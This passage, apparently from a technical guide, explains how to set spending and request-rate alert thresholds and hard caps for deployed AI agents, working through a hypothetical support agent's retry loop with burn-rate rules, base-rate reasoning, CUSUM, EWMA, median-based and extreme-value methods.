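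The coding sessions in *TraceLab* have a much longer tail than this example. Between 1% and 10% of them cost more than $48.50, which is five times the mean. With a limit at five times the mean, an agent with the same tail and the support agent's 1,000 sessions a day would trigger between 10 and 100 alerts daily.

The rule of three standard deviations sets the limit so high that a fault could waste hundreds of dollars without reaching it. The published mean, median and percentiles roughly fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve. On that assumption, the standard deviation is about $154 and the limit would be about $470, or 770 times the median session's cost.

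The same assumption gives a geometric standard deviation of about 10.5, compared with 1.34 for Smékal's repeats. The samples are very different, but such a large gap suggests that most variation between deployed sessions comes from the work people give the agent and the set-up they use. Calculating a separate baseline for each type of task should therefore make faults easier to see, provided each type has enough sessions.

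### Missing data

No public dataset of production agents appears to include labels for usage faults. Researchers can therefore count how many sessions cross a threshold, but they can't tell which alerts would be false alarms or how many faults the threshold would miss.

The public data from *TraceLab* include token counts and timings but omit the text of messages and tool results for privacy, which makes it hard to tell a retry loop from a difficult debugging session. Arya and colleagues can't release their Microsoft records, so they plan to publish a program that generates artificial ones. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) releases a year of production data with 6.12 billion requests, but the data cover general use of language models.

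*SWE-chat* (2026) is a more promising starting point because it has both transcripts and token counts for almost 18,000 coding sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, some of them from that dataset, for conflicts between what developers wanted and what agents did. Such conflicts are a different problem from excessive usage, since an agent can ignore an instruction while using very few tokens.

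Most of the cost data also come from coding, so there is little direct evidence about customer service. The company running the support agent could collect its own data by reading the most expensive 1% of sessions, ten a day, and recording which ones were faults.

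## Calculating fixed thresholds for spend and request rate

An operator with no record of past faults can still calculate a fixed threshold. A fault costs money at some rate until someone stops it, so:

loss = excess spending rate × (time to trip + data lag + response time)

The excess spending rate is what the fault adds to normal spending. The time to trip is how long the fault takes to push usage over the threshold. Data lag is the delay before that usage appears in the data the alert reads. Response time is the time from the alert until someone stops the fault.

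Suppose the support agent has an alert at $25 in a rolling hour. Normal use accounts for $8.33 of that, so the retry loop has to add $16.67, which takes about 5.6 minutes at $3 a minute. If the alert uses live data and someone stops the loop 30 minutes after it fires, the loss is about $107. If the data lags by 24 hours, as AWS's billing data can, the loss is about $4,427 with the same threshold and response time.

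Only $16.67 of the $107 is spent before the alert trips. That amount is the same for a faster fault, which trips the alert sooner. Ten retry loops running at once would trip it in 33 seconds but cost $917, nearly all of it during the half-hour response. Once the threshold is reasonably low, the operator saves more by responding faster than by lowering the threshold further.

The calculation should use the longest likely response time. If nobody reads alerts between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, a loop that trips the alert on Friday evening costs over $11,000.

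A slow fault may not trigger the hourly alert. One that adds $16 an hour keeps the hourly total below $25 but uses up the month's spare $1,500 in under four days. A second alert, set at $300 in a rolling 24-hour period, would catch it after six and a quarter hours.

### Working back from a tolerable loss

The operator can also start with an acceptable loss and solve for the threshold:

threshold = normal spending in the window + tolerable loss − excess rate × (data lag + response time)

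With live data and a 30-minute response, a tolerable loss of $150 gives the support agent an hourly threshold of $8.33 + $150 − $90, or about $68. A tolerable loss of $100 lowers the threshold to about $18. At $90, the threshold equals normal hourly spending, so the alert would be on all the time. Keeping this loop's cost below $90 would require a faster response, whatever the threshold.

The threshold also has to be higher than a healthy agent's spending in its busiest hour. A customer with a complicated problem that costs $11 brings the hourly total to about $19, so an $18 threshold would trigger an alert for every such customer. A $25 threshold allows one of them in an hour but not two. On the day with twenty long sessions, about one hour in five would contain two or more if the sessions started at random times. If all the company's customers wrote in during an eight-hour working day,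 normal spending alone would reach $25 an hour.

If the busiest healthy hour costs more than the threshold the formula gives, an alert can't meet the target, and the operator needs a faster response or a hard cap. With a 24-hour data lag and a 30-minute response, the minimum loss from the retry loop is $4,410, almost three times the month's spare budget, so only a cap that reads faster data would help. According to *Cost Alerting & Budgets* (2026), a set of course notes, a budget check in the agent's own code stops a runaway loop instantly and a provider's cap takes minutes, while a cloud budget alert takes hours and doesn't stop the loop.

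An operator can shorten the data lag by alerting on activity. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, AWS's activity log records model calls within minutes. The operator can multiply the number of calls by an estimated price per call, or add up the token counts providers return with each response.

### Choosing a request-rate limit

A very short window can trigger frequent alerts on ordinary traffic, even though request counts have almost no data lag. Suppose customers' sessions start at random and each makes its ten calls within a minute. An alert at 30 calls in one minute would then fire whenever three sessions start in the same minute, about 48 times a day.

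An alert at 150 calls in five minutes allows the same average rate, but 15 sessions would have to start within five minutes to trigger it. If calls are counted in separate five-minute blocks, that would happen about once in two and a half years. Real customers arrive in bunches, for instance after an outage, so false alarms would be more common than that estimate, but still far rarer than with the one-minute window.

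The retry loop trips the one-minute alert after 23 seconds and the five-minute alert after just under two minutes, so the longer window adds less than $5 of spend before the alert.

The operator can also cap the request rate to slow the fault, which reduces the excess rate in the loss formula. If the support agent can make no more than 30 calls a minute and the loop competes with customers for them, the loop gets about 27. If the operator takes 30 minutes to respond, the loop then costs about $40 instead of $90, but more than half of the customers' calls fail during that time.

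### Alerts at percentages of the budget

Percentage alerts have no fixed time to trip, because it depends on how much the agent has already spent that month. The retry loop and normal use together spend $188.33 an hour, which gives these times on the $7,500 budget, ignoring data lag:

| Start of the loop | 50% alert | 80% alert | Loop's cost at the next alert |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Start of day 1 | After 20 hours | After 32 hours | $3,584 |
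| After 20 normal days | Already sent on day 19 | After 10.6 hours | $1,912 |
| After 28 normal days | Already sent on day 19 | After 2.1 hours | $382 |

In the second case, the next alert arrives when the loop has already cost more than the month's spare $1,500.

Adding more alert levels shortens the wait but produces more routine messages. With an alert at every 10% of the budget, the longest wait is about four hours, during which the loop costs $717. But the operator receives eight alerts in every normal month.

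Most percentage alerts fire only once per budget period. Huawei Cloud's *How Do Budget Alerts Work?* gives an example with a $10,000 monthly budget and an alert at 80%. Spending reaches $8,000 early on 12 January, which triggers the alert. Huawei Cloud then sends no more alerts that month unless the customer raises the budget and spending reaches 80% of the new amount. If spending continued at the same rate, January would cost about $22,300.

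Percentage thresholds make more sense for a person's own allowance. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a system for controlling employees' use of AI models, gives an example rule that emails the user at 90% of a monthly allowance, then blocks further use and sends another email at 100%. The last 10% gives the user time to slow down. For the support agent, the last 10% is $750, which lasts almost four days in normal use but only four hours with the retry loop running.

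Some operators compare spending so far with the amount the budget allows by that date. Metabase, which sells data dashboards, suggests notifying someone at 1.1 times the planned pace and paging the owner at 1.25 times, but cites no test of either number. If the retry loop starts after ten normal days, the support agent's total reaches 1.1 times the planned amount in 4.2 hours, at a cost of $763. If it starts after twenty days, this takes 8.5 hours and costs $1,527, because the agent is further under budget when the loop starts. On the first day of the month there is no underspend, so a single hour costing more than $11.46 would trigger the alert.

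### Burn-rate alerts

A burn-rate alert depends only on recent spending, so it works the same way on any day of the month. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its site reliability workbook, explains the method for errors. A service with a target of answering 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days can fail on 0.1% of them, which is its error budget. A burn rate of 1 uses up the budget in exactly 30 days, and a burn rate of 2 uses it up in 15.

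burn rate = share of budget used × (length of budget period ÷ length of window)

Using 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720, or 14.4. Google recommends starting with three rules. The two faster rules trigger a page, equivalent to a critical alert here, and the slowest opens a ticket, equivalent to a warning. The table applies all three rules to the support agent's whole monthly budget.

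| Rule | Burn rate | Limit | Normal spending in the window | Retry loop trips it after | Level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2% in 1 hour | 14.4 | $150 | $8.33 | 47 minutes | Critical |
| 5% in 6 hours | 6 | $375 | $50 | 1 hour 48 minutes | Critical |
| 10% in 3 days | 1 | $750 | $600 | 50 minutes | Warning |

With live data and a 30-minute response, the one-hour rule limits the loss to about $232. That is more than twice the loss with the $25 alert, but 12 of the $11 sessions can run in the same hour without triggering the rule. It suits a critical alert that may wake someone, and the operator could keep the $25 alert as a warning.

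Google advises against requiring a value to stay above a threshold for a set time before an alert fires. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. An alert that requires ten minutes of continuous errors never fires, even after the failures have used 35% of the month's error budget. A retry loop that pauses every few minutes could fail to trigger a spending alert for the same reason. A rolling total avoids this problem because the pauses don't reset it.

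### Why the slowest rule transfers badly

In the table, the three-day rule trips almost an hour before the six-hour rule, although it is meant for slower problems. This happens because normal use has already taken up $600 of the three-day rule's $750 limit.

A healthy service should use very little of its error budget. If its target is 99.9% success and it normally fails on 0.01% of requests, its burn rate is 0.1, and errors have to rise tenfold to trip the slowest rule. But operators expect to spend most of a cost budget. The support agent normally runs at a burn rate of 0.8, so a 25% rise in spending would trip the same rule. An agent expected to spend its whole budget would be close to tripping it all month.

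Suppose the support agent costs $256 on weekdays and $60 on weekend days, which still averages $200 a day. Three consecutive weekdays cost $768, so the rule fires every week in a normal month.

Google's *How to alert on SLOs* suggests starting with only the one-hour and six-hour rules, which avoids this problem. But neither rule would catch the added spending from the support agent's new browser tools. At $332 a day, the agent's burn rate is only 1.3, but that is still enough to exceed the monthly budget. If spending is spread evenly through the day, the three-day rule fires about 27 hours after the change.

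For spending, it is better to extend the slow window to seven days, so that it always includes a weekend. The limit at a burn rate of 1 is then $1,750, compared with normal spending of $1,400. This rule catches the browser tools early enough for a warning, after about two and two-thirds days, when they have cost $350 of the month's spare $1,500.

The faster rules can miss a fault when the budget is large. Google notes that a service promising only 90% success can't trip the one-hour rule, because even a complete outage uses only 1.4% of its error budget in an hour. Similarly, the retry loop spends at most $180 an hour. If an agent normally uses 80% of its budget, the loop can't trip the one-hour rule once the monthly budget exceeds about $9,500, or the six-hour rule once it exceeds about $25,000. A company that moves ten support agents onto one shared budget of $75,000 would lose both alerts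 for this fault.

Small budgets cause false alarms. In Google's example, a service receives ten requests an hour, and one failed request uses 13.9% of its monthly error budget. An agent with a $75 monthly budget has a one-hour limit of $1.50, so a single legitimate $11 session would trigger a page. Google suggests lengthening the measurement window or combining small services that tend to fail together. The operator could also require spending to reach a minimum dollar amount before it triggers a critical alert.

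*The CASE Framework* (2026) includes cost overruns in an error budget for an agent's decisions, alongside invented actions and policy breaches. As the budget runs down, the operator gives the agent less freedom and sends more of its work to people for review. Counting overruns makes the burn-rate rules easier to transfer, because healthy agents should have few of them. Suppose the company allows 1% of the support agent's sessions, or 300 a month, to cost more than $1. Twenty long sessions a day would use up that allowance in 15 days and trip the three-day rule. The retry loop would count as only one overrun no matter how much it spent, so the operator would still need a limit in dollars.

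### How many alerts are real

A threshold can catch nearly every fault and still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is faulty, and an alert detects 99% of faulty sessions but also fires for 1% of healthy ones. Among 10,000 sessions, it will catch the faulty one 99% of the time and raise about 100 false alarms:

share of alerts that are real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

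*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the same numbers for a medical test and then applies the argument to computer break-ins. Its example is a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. Detecting only 70% of intrusions lowers that share to 58%. With perfect detection but a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share is about 2%.

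The same holds for the support agent, which runs 1,000 sessions a day and would have one faulty session every ten days:

| Healthy sessions that trigger an alert | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1% | 10 a day | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1 a day | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 every 10 days | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 every 100 days | 91% |

The 99th percentile of healthy sessions is therefore a poor threshold for waking someone, because 1% of healthy sessions exceed it by definition. For half the alerts to be real, the operator would need the 99.99th percentile, which the support agent's healthy sessions exceed only once every ten days. Estimating that percentile reliably would take months of data. Because costs have a long tail, the threshold could also be high enough to miss moderately expensive faults.

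Checking the whole agent's spending once an hour reduces false alarms because there are far fewer checks. At the same fault rate, the support agent has three faulty sessions in a 30-day month, or three faulty hours out of 720. If an hourly alert also detects 99% of faults and fires in 1% of healthy hours, it raises about seven false alarms a month, compared with 300 for the session alert, and 29% of its alerts are real. However, the hourly alert misses small faults, since one $2 session barely changes the hourly total.

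A better detector also has this problem. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) tested software that estimates the probability that a transaction will exceed its budget and pauses it if that probability passes a threshold. On 20,000 test transactions, a 50% threshold caught 74% of runaways, cut total spending by 9.3% and paused 4.1% of the transactions that would have stayed within budget. If 3% of an operator's sessions were runaways, about 36% of the pauses would be justified. If only 1 in 10,000 were runaways, about 1 pause in 555 would be justified, and the software would pause 41 of the support agent's healthy sessions a day. An operator should estimate how common faults are before using test results like these.

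When faults are rare, an operator can wait before acting on an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is costly, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. Waiting suits the retry loop because each extra minute costs only $3, and a healthy long session may finish by itself. An operator could send a critical alert only if a session keeps spending heavily for several minutes after it first exceeds its limit. However, the false positive rate for two alerts together is higher than the product of their separate rates, because the same difficult customer can trigger both.

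### Limits for calls, sessions, agents and accounts

A hard cap on each session reduces the need to judge every expensive session by hand, but it doesn't cover every fault. Suppose a scheduling bug starts ten unnecessary sessions a minute. Each costs the usual $0.20, well below the $1 session cap, while the agent's total rises by $2 a minute. The $25 hourly alert catches the bug in a little over eight minutes. The support agent therefore needs limits at several levels, for example:

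| Scope | Limit | Response | Fault it addresses |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Call | $0.25, estimated before sending | Refuse the call | A tool returns an enormous file |
| Session | $1 | Stop the session | The retry loop |
| Agent | $25 in an hour | Send an alert | Too many ordinary sessions |
| Agent | $600 in a day | Stop the agent | Nobody answers the alert |
| Account | $7,500 in a month | Provider blocks use | Spending that the operator's own counts miss |

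The narrower caps should stop a fault before it reaches the wider ones, which affect more customers. Without a session cap, a retry loop that starts at midnight would reach the daily cap in a little over three hours, and customers would then have no support agent for almost 21 hours. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) recommends provider-side caps where available because the operator's own code can't bypass them, but notes that AWS's session-level caps can't divide a budget among several agents in one session.

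*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes budgets for each agent and session, covering tool calls, changes to a system, tokens and spending. It also describes a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and hands the problem to a person after the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing. For the support agent, a limit of five identical failed requests would end the retry loop after about five seconds and $0.25. This limit would stop the loop sooner than the session cap, without affecting long sessions that are making progress.

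To enforce a cap, a program has to check the budget before each call and reserve enough money for it. If the program checks only after a call, the last call can take spending over the limit. Checking beforehand without a reservation also fails when several agents share a budget. Khan ran three agents at once on a shared budget of 60 units, with each call costing 23. In all 30 trials, all three agents checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69. When each agent had to lock the budget and reserve its money first, no trial went over budget.

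Reservations can also block calls that the budget would have covered. In Khan's test, each agent reserved 31 units because it couldn't know the cost in advance. Only one of the three could run, although two would have cost 46 units in total. His default estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost on average. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the estimate close to the true cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. Khan also warns that some models' hidden reasoning is billed beyond the output limit, so even a cautious reservation can be too small.

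A session cap therefore has to be higher than the amount the operator expects the session to spend. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum cap by adding each call's reservation to the spending before that call and taking the highest sum, or the session's total cost if that is larger. A normal support session has spent $0.171 before its tenth call. If that call could produce up to 8,000 tokens of output, its reservation is $0.102, so the session needs a cap of at least $0.273, although it spends only $0.20 in total.

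The operator also has to prevent an agent from getting a new budget by retrying or starting another agent. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, counts each process's usage toward the totals for that process and every process above it, so a session that starts five helper agents still has a single total. The design counts calls and tokens but doesn't calculate the provider's bill, so the operator has to add prices separately.

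Chen and colleagues give each step of a task a one-time budget and keep a separate, limited pool for recovering interrupted steps. Retries can't refill either. They tested this on simulated customer-service tasks in areas such as retail, airlines and telecoms. Without attacks, one model's overall success was 76% with or without the controls, and another's was 86% with them and 83% without. Total token use changed by less than 2%.

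Under attack, the controls cut token use by 76.9% with the largest tool outputs but by only 5.1% with the most intense repeated errors. Repeated errors are closer to the retry loop, but each task had at most four injected errors, so the experiment didn't test an endless loop. The recovery pool mattered more for customers. Across the three types of attack, tasks succeeded 55% to 64% of the time with the pool and 21% to 31% without it. For the support agent, this suggests allowing a stopped session one small extension, such as $0.50, after checking that it isn't repeating itself. The session's total cost still couldn't exceed $1.50.

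Limits can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, spending rules are on by default because a cap that someone forgets to enable does nothing. AWS recommends recurring budgets because a budget for a single period expires and its alerts stop. It also warns that when an account leaves a company's group of accounts, its budget starts tracking only new costs, and AWS doesn't notify anyone.

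### Suppressing duplicate alerts

One fault can trigger several alerts, and each alert can send many messages. If nobody stops the retry loop, it trips the $25 alert after about six minutes and all three of Google's burn-rate rules within two hours. If the monitoring software checks the $25 alert every minute and sends a message each time, the operator receives about 30 messages during a half-hour response.

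Google recommends suppressing duplicate alerts when a fault trips more than one burn-rate rule. For the support agent, the software could open one incident and add later alerts to it. It doesn't need to send another message when a warning arrives during a critical incident, but a critical alert that follows a warning needs its own message because someone now has to act immediately.

The software should also send another message if the fault gets much worse. If it notifies the operator when hourly spending reaches $25, $50 and $100, the messages arrive about 6, 14 and 31 minutes into the retry loop. The operator gets three messages that show spending rising instead of 30 that repeat the same warning. Suppressing all further alerts for the rest of the day would be risky because a second fault could begin unnoticed.

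The alert also has to clear soon after someone fixes the fault. If the operator stops the retry loop after 77 minutes, the three-day total stays above $750 for another 71 hours. Google's solution adds a shorter window, one twelfth the length of the main one, and keeps the alert active only while both are over their limits. If the three-day rule also has a six-hour window, the support agent's warning clears about six hours after the loop stops. The one-hour rule gets a five-minute window with a limit of $12.50. The loop spends more than that while running, and the alert clears about a minute after the loop stops.

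## How adaptive thresholds work and where they fail

Monitoring software recalculates an adaptive threshold from the agent's own past use, so nobody has to change the limit each time the business grows. The main weakness is that a fault that lasts long enough becomes part of that past use. In the examples below, the support agent's daily cost again averages $200, with a standard deviation of $20.

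### A rolling mean plus k standard deviations

limit = m + k·s

Here m is the mean of the readings in a rolling window, s is their standard deviation and k is a number the operator chooses. For the support agent, k = 2 gives a threshold of $240 and k = 3 gives $260. The method assumes that normal use stays at about the same level throughout the window and that readings scatter around that level in a bell curve. It catches sudden jumps well.

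The window should leave out the reading being tested, because a very high reading raises both the mean and the standard deviation. In a window of n readings, no reading can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean, however large it is. For seven daily readings that maximum is 2.27, so an alert set at three standard deviations can never fire if its seven-day window includes today.

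AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* gives a ready-made query that avoids this mistake. It sets the threshold at the median plus three standard deviations, both taken over a 60-minute window that ends one minute ago. With one reading a minute, the query would catch the retry loop at once, but the alert would clear about eight minutes later with the loop still running. This happens because the faulty readings raise the standard deviation as they enter the window. If a share f of the window is faulty, the standard deviation is roughly the size of the jump times √(f(1 − f)). Once eight of the 60 readings are faulty, three standard deviations exceed the whole jump, whatever its size. The loop has cost only $24 by then, and an operator could reasonably conclude from the cleared alert that the fault is over.

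### False alarms with one check a minute

Some healthy readings exceed any limit of this kind. On a bell curve, 2.28% of readings lie more than two standard deviations above the mean and 0.135% lie more than three above it. One check a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If the readings are independent and only upward departures count, the false alarms are:

| Limit | One measure | 100 agents with three measures each |
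|---|---:|---:|
| Two standard deviations | 33 a day | 9,800 a day |
| Three standard deviations | 1.9 a day | 580 a day |

To get only one false alarm a month from all 300 measures, the operator would need a limit of about 5.2 standard deviations. At three standard deviations, hourly checks would reduce false alarms from 580 a day to about 10.

The support agent's calls per minute don't follow a bell curve, because in half of all minutes no customer starts a session. Suppose again that sessions start at random and make their ten calls within a minute. The mean is then 6.9 calls and the standard deviation 8.3, so the limits at two and three standard deviations above the mean are about 24 and 32 calls. An alert at the lower limit fires 48 times a day, as often as the earlier alert at 30 calls. An alert at the higher limit fires when four or more sessions start in the same minute, which happens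 eight times a day, four times as often as the bell curve predicts.

The standard deviation is itself an estimate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, simulated 10,000 estimates, each from 25 small samples. Half were too low, and a tenth were more than 10% too low. With a threshold at three standard deviations, an estimate 10% too low raises false alarms from 1.9 to 5 a day. Errors of 20% are common with 14 daily readings.

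Readings are also rarely independent, since one busy minute tends to follow another. This groups the readings above the limit, so the operator gets fewer and longer alerts, but it doesn't change the expected number of those readings.

Grouping of breaches matters more when an alert requires several in a row. If readings are independent, three consecutive minutes above two standard deviations occur about once every two months for each measure. If a reading that follows a breach has an 80% chance of also being a breach, the same rule fires about four times a day. Overlapping windows make such grouping likely because a five-minute total computed every minute shares four of its five minutes with the previous total.

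Microsoft's *Announcing Azure Monitor AIOps alerts with Dynamic Thresholds* gives a default of four breaches within 20 minutes. The breaches don't have to be consecutive, so a retry loop that sometimes pauses can still trigger the alert. With one-minute checks, waiting for the fourth breach lets a continuous loop run about three minutes longer and cost about $9 more, which is worth it for fewer false alarms.

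### Exponentially weighted averages

A rolling mean gives each reading in the window equal weight and then drops it entirely. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) reduces the weight of old readings gradually:

new average = λ × latest reading + (1 − λ) × previous average

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. If the support agent's average is $200 and an hour of the retry loop brings today's cost to $380, a weight of 0.25 moves the average to $245. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, documentation for a statistics package, a weight of 2/(w + 1) gives the same long-run limits as a rolling window of w readings. A weight of 0.25 therefore corresponds to a seven-day window.

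A baseline that uses the average relies on the same assumptions as one that uses a rolling mean, and it detects the same jumps. But it is easier to run for thousands of sessions or agents because the program stores only one number for each.

### Limits based on the median

In *Detecting outliers*, Leys, Klein and colleagues (2013) recommend using the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the mean and standard deviation, because outliers distort both. The MAD is the median of the readings' distances from their own median.

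limit = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD

The constant makes the result match a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, as Lin notes in the documentation for an outlier-detection function.

Suppose the support agent's last seven days cost $180, $190, $195, $200, $205, $215 and $1,000, with the $1,000 caused by a retry loop. A limit set at the mean plus three standard deviations would be $1,223, so a second loop could run for over five and a half hours the next day without an alert. The median is $200 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is $10, which gives a limit of about $244. One faulty day barely changes this limit, and it remains useful if well under half the days in the window are faulty.

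Median-based limits can be too low, though. Oracle's *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)* warns that they can flag values that aren't extreme, especially when more than half the values are the same. In the earlier example, 120 of the 200 support sessions cost exactly $0.20, so the MAD is zero, the limit is $0.20, and the software flags all 40 sessions that cost $0.30. The operator can prevent this by setting a minimum margin in dollars.

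Long tails cause a similar problem. If the costs of the coding sessions in *TraceLab* follow the lognormal distribution assumed earlier, the limit would be about $3.20, and roughly a quarter of healthy sessions would exceed it. Taking logarithms of the costs first helps when sessions are similar. With the spread that Smékal found in repeated runs, a limit three standard deviations above the mean of the logarithms works out to $0.48 for a session that typically costs $0.20. For the much wider spread in *TraceLab*, the same method gives about $700, so the operator would do better to separate task types first.

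### Seasonal bands and the Monday peak

Suppose customers send more requests after the weekend, so the support agent costs $290 every Monday and $185 on each of the other six days. The average is still $200. A fixed limit of $250 a day flags every Monday, or 52 normal days a year. Raising it to $320 stops those alerts, but Tuesday's cost could rise by almost 73% without triggering one.

A seven-day rolling baseline is only a partial fix. It always includes one Monday, but the next Monday is still 2.27 standard deviations above the baseline's mean, so a warning set at two standard deviations fires every week.

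A seasonal band solves this by comparing each reading with earlier readings from the same point in the cycle:

limit = usual value for this hour and weekday + margin

With a 25% margin on daily cost, the limit is $363 on Mondays and $231 on Tuesdays. Separate limits for each weekday can catch a fault that doesn't look unusual for the week as a whole, such as a Monday-sized bill on a Sunday. The method assumes that the weekly pattern repeats.

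The drawback of adaptive thresholds is that they need a lot of history. A limit for each of the week's 168 hours gains only one reading a week. CloudWatch trains its model on at most two weeks of data, which include only two Mondays. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* says its software needs at least three weeks of data to detect a weekly pattern and may miss patterns that repeat twice a week or every two hours.

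*Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal, 2017) describes a method from Twitter that needs less data for each hour. It estimates the trend and the seasonal pattern, subtracts them, and applies the median and median absolute deviation (MAD) to what is left, so readings from every hour can contribute to one estimate of normal variation.

Adaptive thresholds still handle rare events poorly. AWS says CloudWatch can't model a one-time event such as Black Friday. A retailer's support agent would probably trigger alerts all day, so the operator should raise the limit beforehand and restore it afterwards.

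### How a moving baseline absorbs slow growth

Suppose the support agent's daily cost starts at $200 and then rises by 5% a day, perhaps because its stored memory keeps growing. If the growth starts on the first day of the month, the budget runs out on day 21 and the month costs about $14,000.

If an agent's cost grows steadily by 5% a day, an alert set at 1.5 times the mean of the previous seven days never fires, because the mean rises too and each day's cost is at most 1.21 times the mean. Even if the cost doubles every week, it stays below 1.5 times the mean. An exponentially weighted average has the same problem. If the most recent day in the average has a weight of λ = 0.25, the ratio of cost to average settles at 1 + (daily growth rate)/λ, which is 1.2 for 5% growth.

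A threshold set in standard deviations can also miss steady growth, because the growth widens the spread of the readings in the window. If cost rises by the same dollar amount each day and nothing else varies, each day's cost is 1.85 standard deviations above the mean of the previous seven days, whether the daily increase is $1 or $100. With 5% daily growth, it is 1.99 standard deviations above the mean, just below AWS's warning level.

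Vendors disagree about whether adaptive thresholds catch gradual change. Microsoft says that slow changes "probably won't trigger an alert" from its dynamic thresholds, which use the last 10 days of data. AWS says that CloudWatch's adaptive bands catch drift that static thresholds miss. Microsoft's account is more plausible wherever the baseline moves with the drift, because the thresholds then move too. CloudWatch also models upward trends, so steady growth could come to fall within its expected band.

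A fixed limit of $250 a day catches this growth on day 5. So does a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small excesses over a reference value:

new sum = max(0, previous sum + today's cost − reference − allowance)

The alert fires when the sum exceeds a limit. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The textbook chapter suggests setting the allowance to half the rise the operator wants to catch quickly. For the support agent, the reference is $200, the allowance is $10 and the limit is $100.

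| Day | Cost | Cost ÷ previous seven-day mean | Cumulative sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $210 | 1.05 | $0 |
| 2 | $221 | 1.09 | $11 |
| 3 | $232 | 1.13 | $32 |
| 4 | $243 | 1.16 | $65 |
| 5 | $255 | 1.19 | $110 |
| 8 | $295 | 1.21 | $325 |

The chart works because the reference stays at $200. Even if cost grows by only 1% a day, the chart fires on day 15. If the software instead used the mean of the previous seven days as the reference, the sum would stay at zero for 25 days.

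CUSUM also avoids a false alert on the Monday peak in this example. Each Monday adds $80 to the sum, and the cheaper days bring it back to zero before the next Monday. A peak above $310 would trigger an alert, so agents with larger weekly swings need a separate reference for each weekday.

The textbook chapter calculates how many readings each method takes, on average, to signal a lasting rise. Its limits cover falls as well as rises, and it assumes independent, normally distributed readings with a known mean and standard deviation. The CUSUM settings match the support agent's, so the results convert directly into dollars. The EWMA column uses a weight of 0.2 and, like CUSUM, a fixed reference.

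| Rise in daily cost | Three standard deviations | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (false alarm) | 370 days | 465 days | 465 days |
| $10 | 155 days | 38 days | 40 days |
| $20 | 44 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| $40 | 6.3 days | 4.0 days | 3.7 days |
| $60 | 2.0 days | 2.6 days | 2.4 days |
| $100 | 1.0 day | 1.7 days | 1.5 days |

CUSUM detects a $20 rise four times as fast as the three-standard-deviation limit and raises fewer false alarms, but it is slower for rises of $60 or more. According to the chapter, practitioners often run both for this reason. An EWMA chart performs similarly to CUSUM for every size of rise in the table, so choosing between them matters less than keeping the reference fixed. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* cautions that successive EWMA values are highly correlated, so the usual rules about several points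 in a row don't apply.

CUSUM also helps with diagnosis, because the last day the sum was zero is roughly when the rise began. The operator can compare that date with the list of recent releases.

### Limits fitted to extreme values

Measuring the support agent's 99.99th percentile by counting sessions would take months of data. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) presents SPOT, a method that estimates such high percentiles from far less data. It relies on a theorem that the highest values of most distributions follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution.

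SPOT starts with about 1,000 readings and sets a preliminary threshold t, usually at the 98th percentile. It fits the curve to the amounts by which readings exceed t. The operator chooses q, the acceptable probability that a healthy reading exceeds the final limit:

limit = t + (b/γ) × [(q·n/N)^(−γ) − 1]

Here n is the number of readings, N is the number above t, b describes how far those N readings typically exceed t, and a higher γ means a longer tail.

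Suppose that 20 of the support agent's 1,000 sessions in a day cost more than $0.60, and that the fit gives b = $0.40 and γ = 0.5. For q = 1 in 10,000, the limit is $11.11. If γ were 0.3, the limit would be $5.80. With only 20 sessions to fit, the typical error in γ is about 0.3, so the operator can't tell from one day of data which limit is right. Several weeks of sessions would narrow the range of plausible limits considerably.

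Choosing t involves a similar compromise. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) explains that a high t leaves few readings to fit, while a low one mixes ordinary readings into the tail. Siffer and colleagues consider the exact value unimportant as long as t is high enough.

The SPOT paper's abstract says the method makes no assumption about the distribution of readings, but SPOT does assume that readings are independent and that their distribution doesn't change. A second version, DSPOT, allows for drift by subtracting a moving average of recent normal readings, so it absorbs slow growth into its baseline, as other moving-baseline methods do.

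Both versions leave flagged readings out of the model, so the retry loop can't raise its own limit. But if a large, legitimate change, such as an approved release, pushes every reading above the limit, DSPOT never updates its average and keeps alerting until someone resets it.

In one test on network traffic, SPOT caught 86% of malicious traffic and flagged less than 4% of harmless traffic. In a test on satellite measurements, DSPOT's upper limit stayed too high after the pattern changed, because the program kept every earlier peak. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

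### New agents and faults in the baseline

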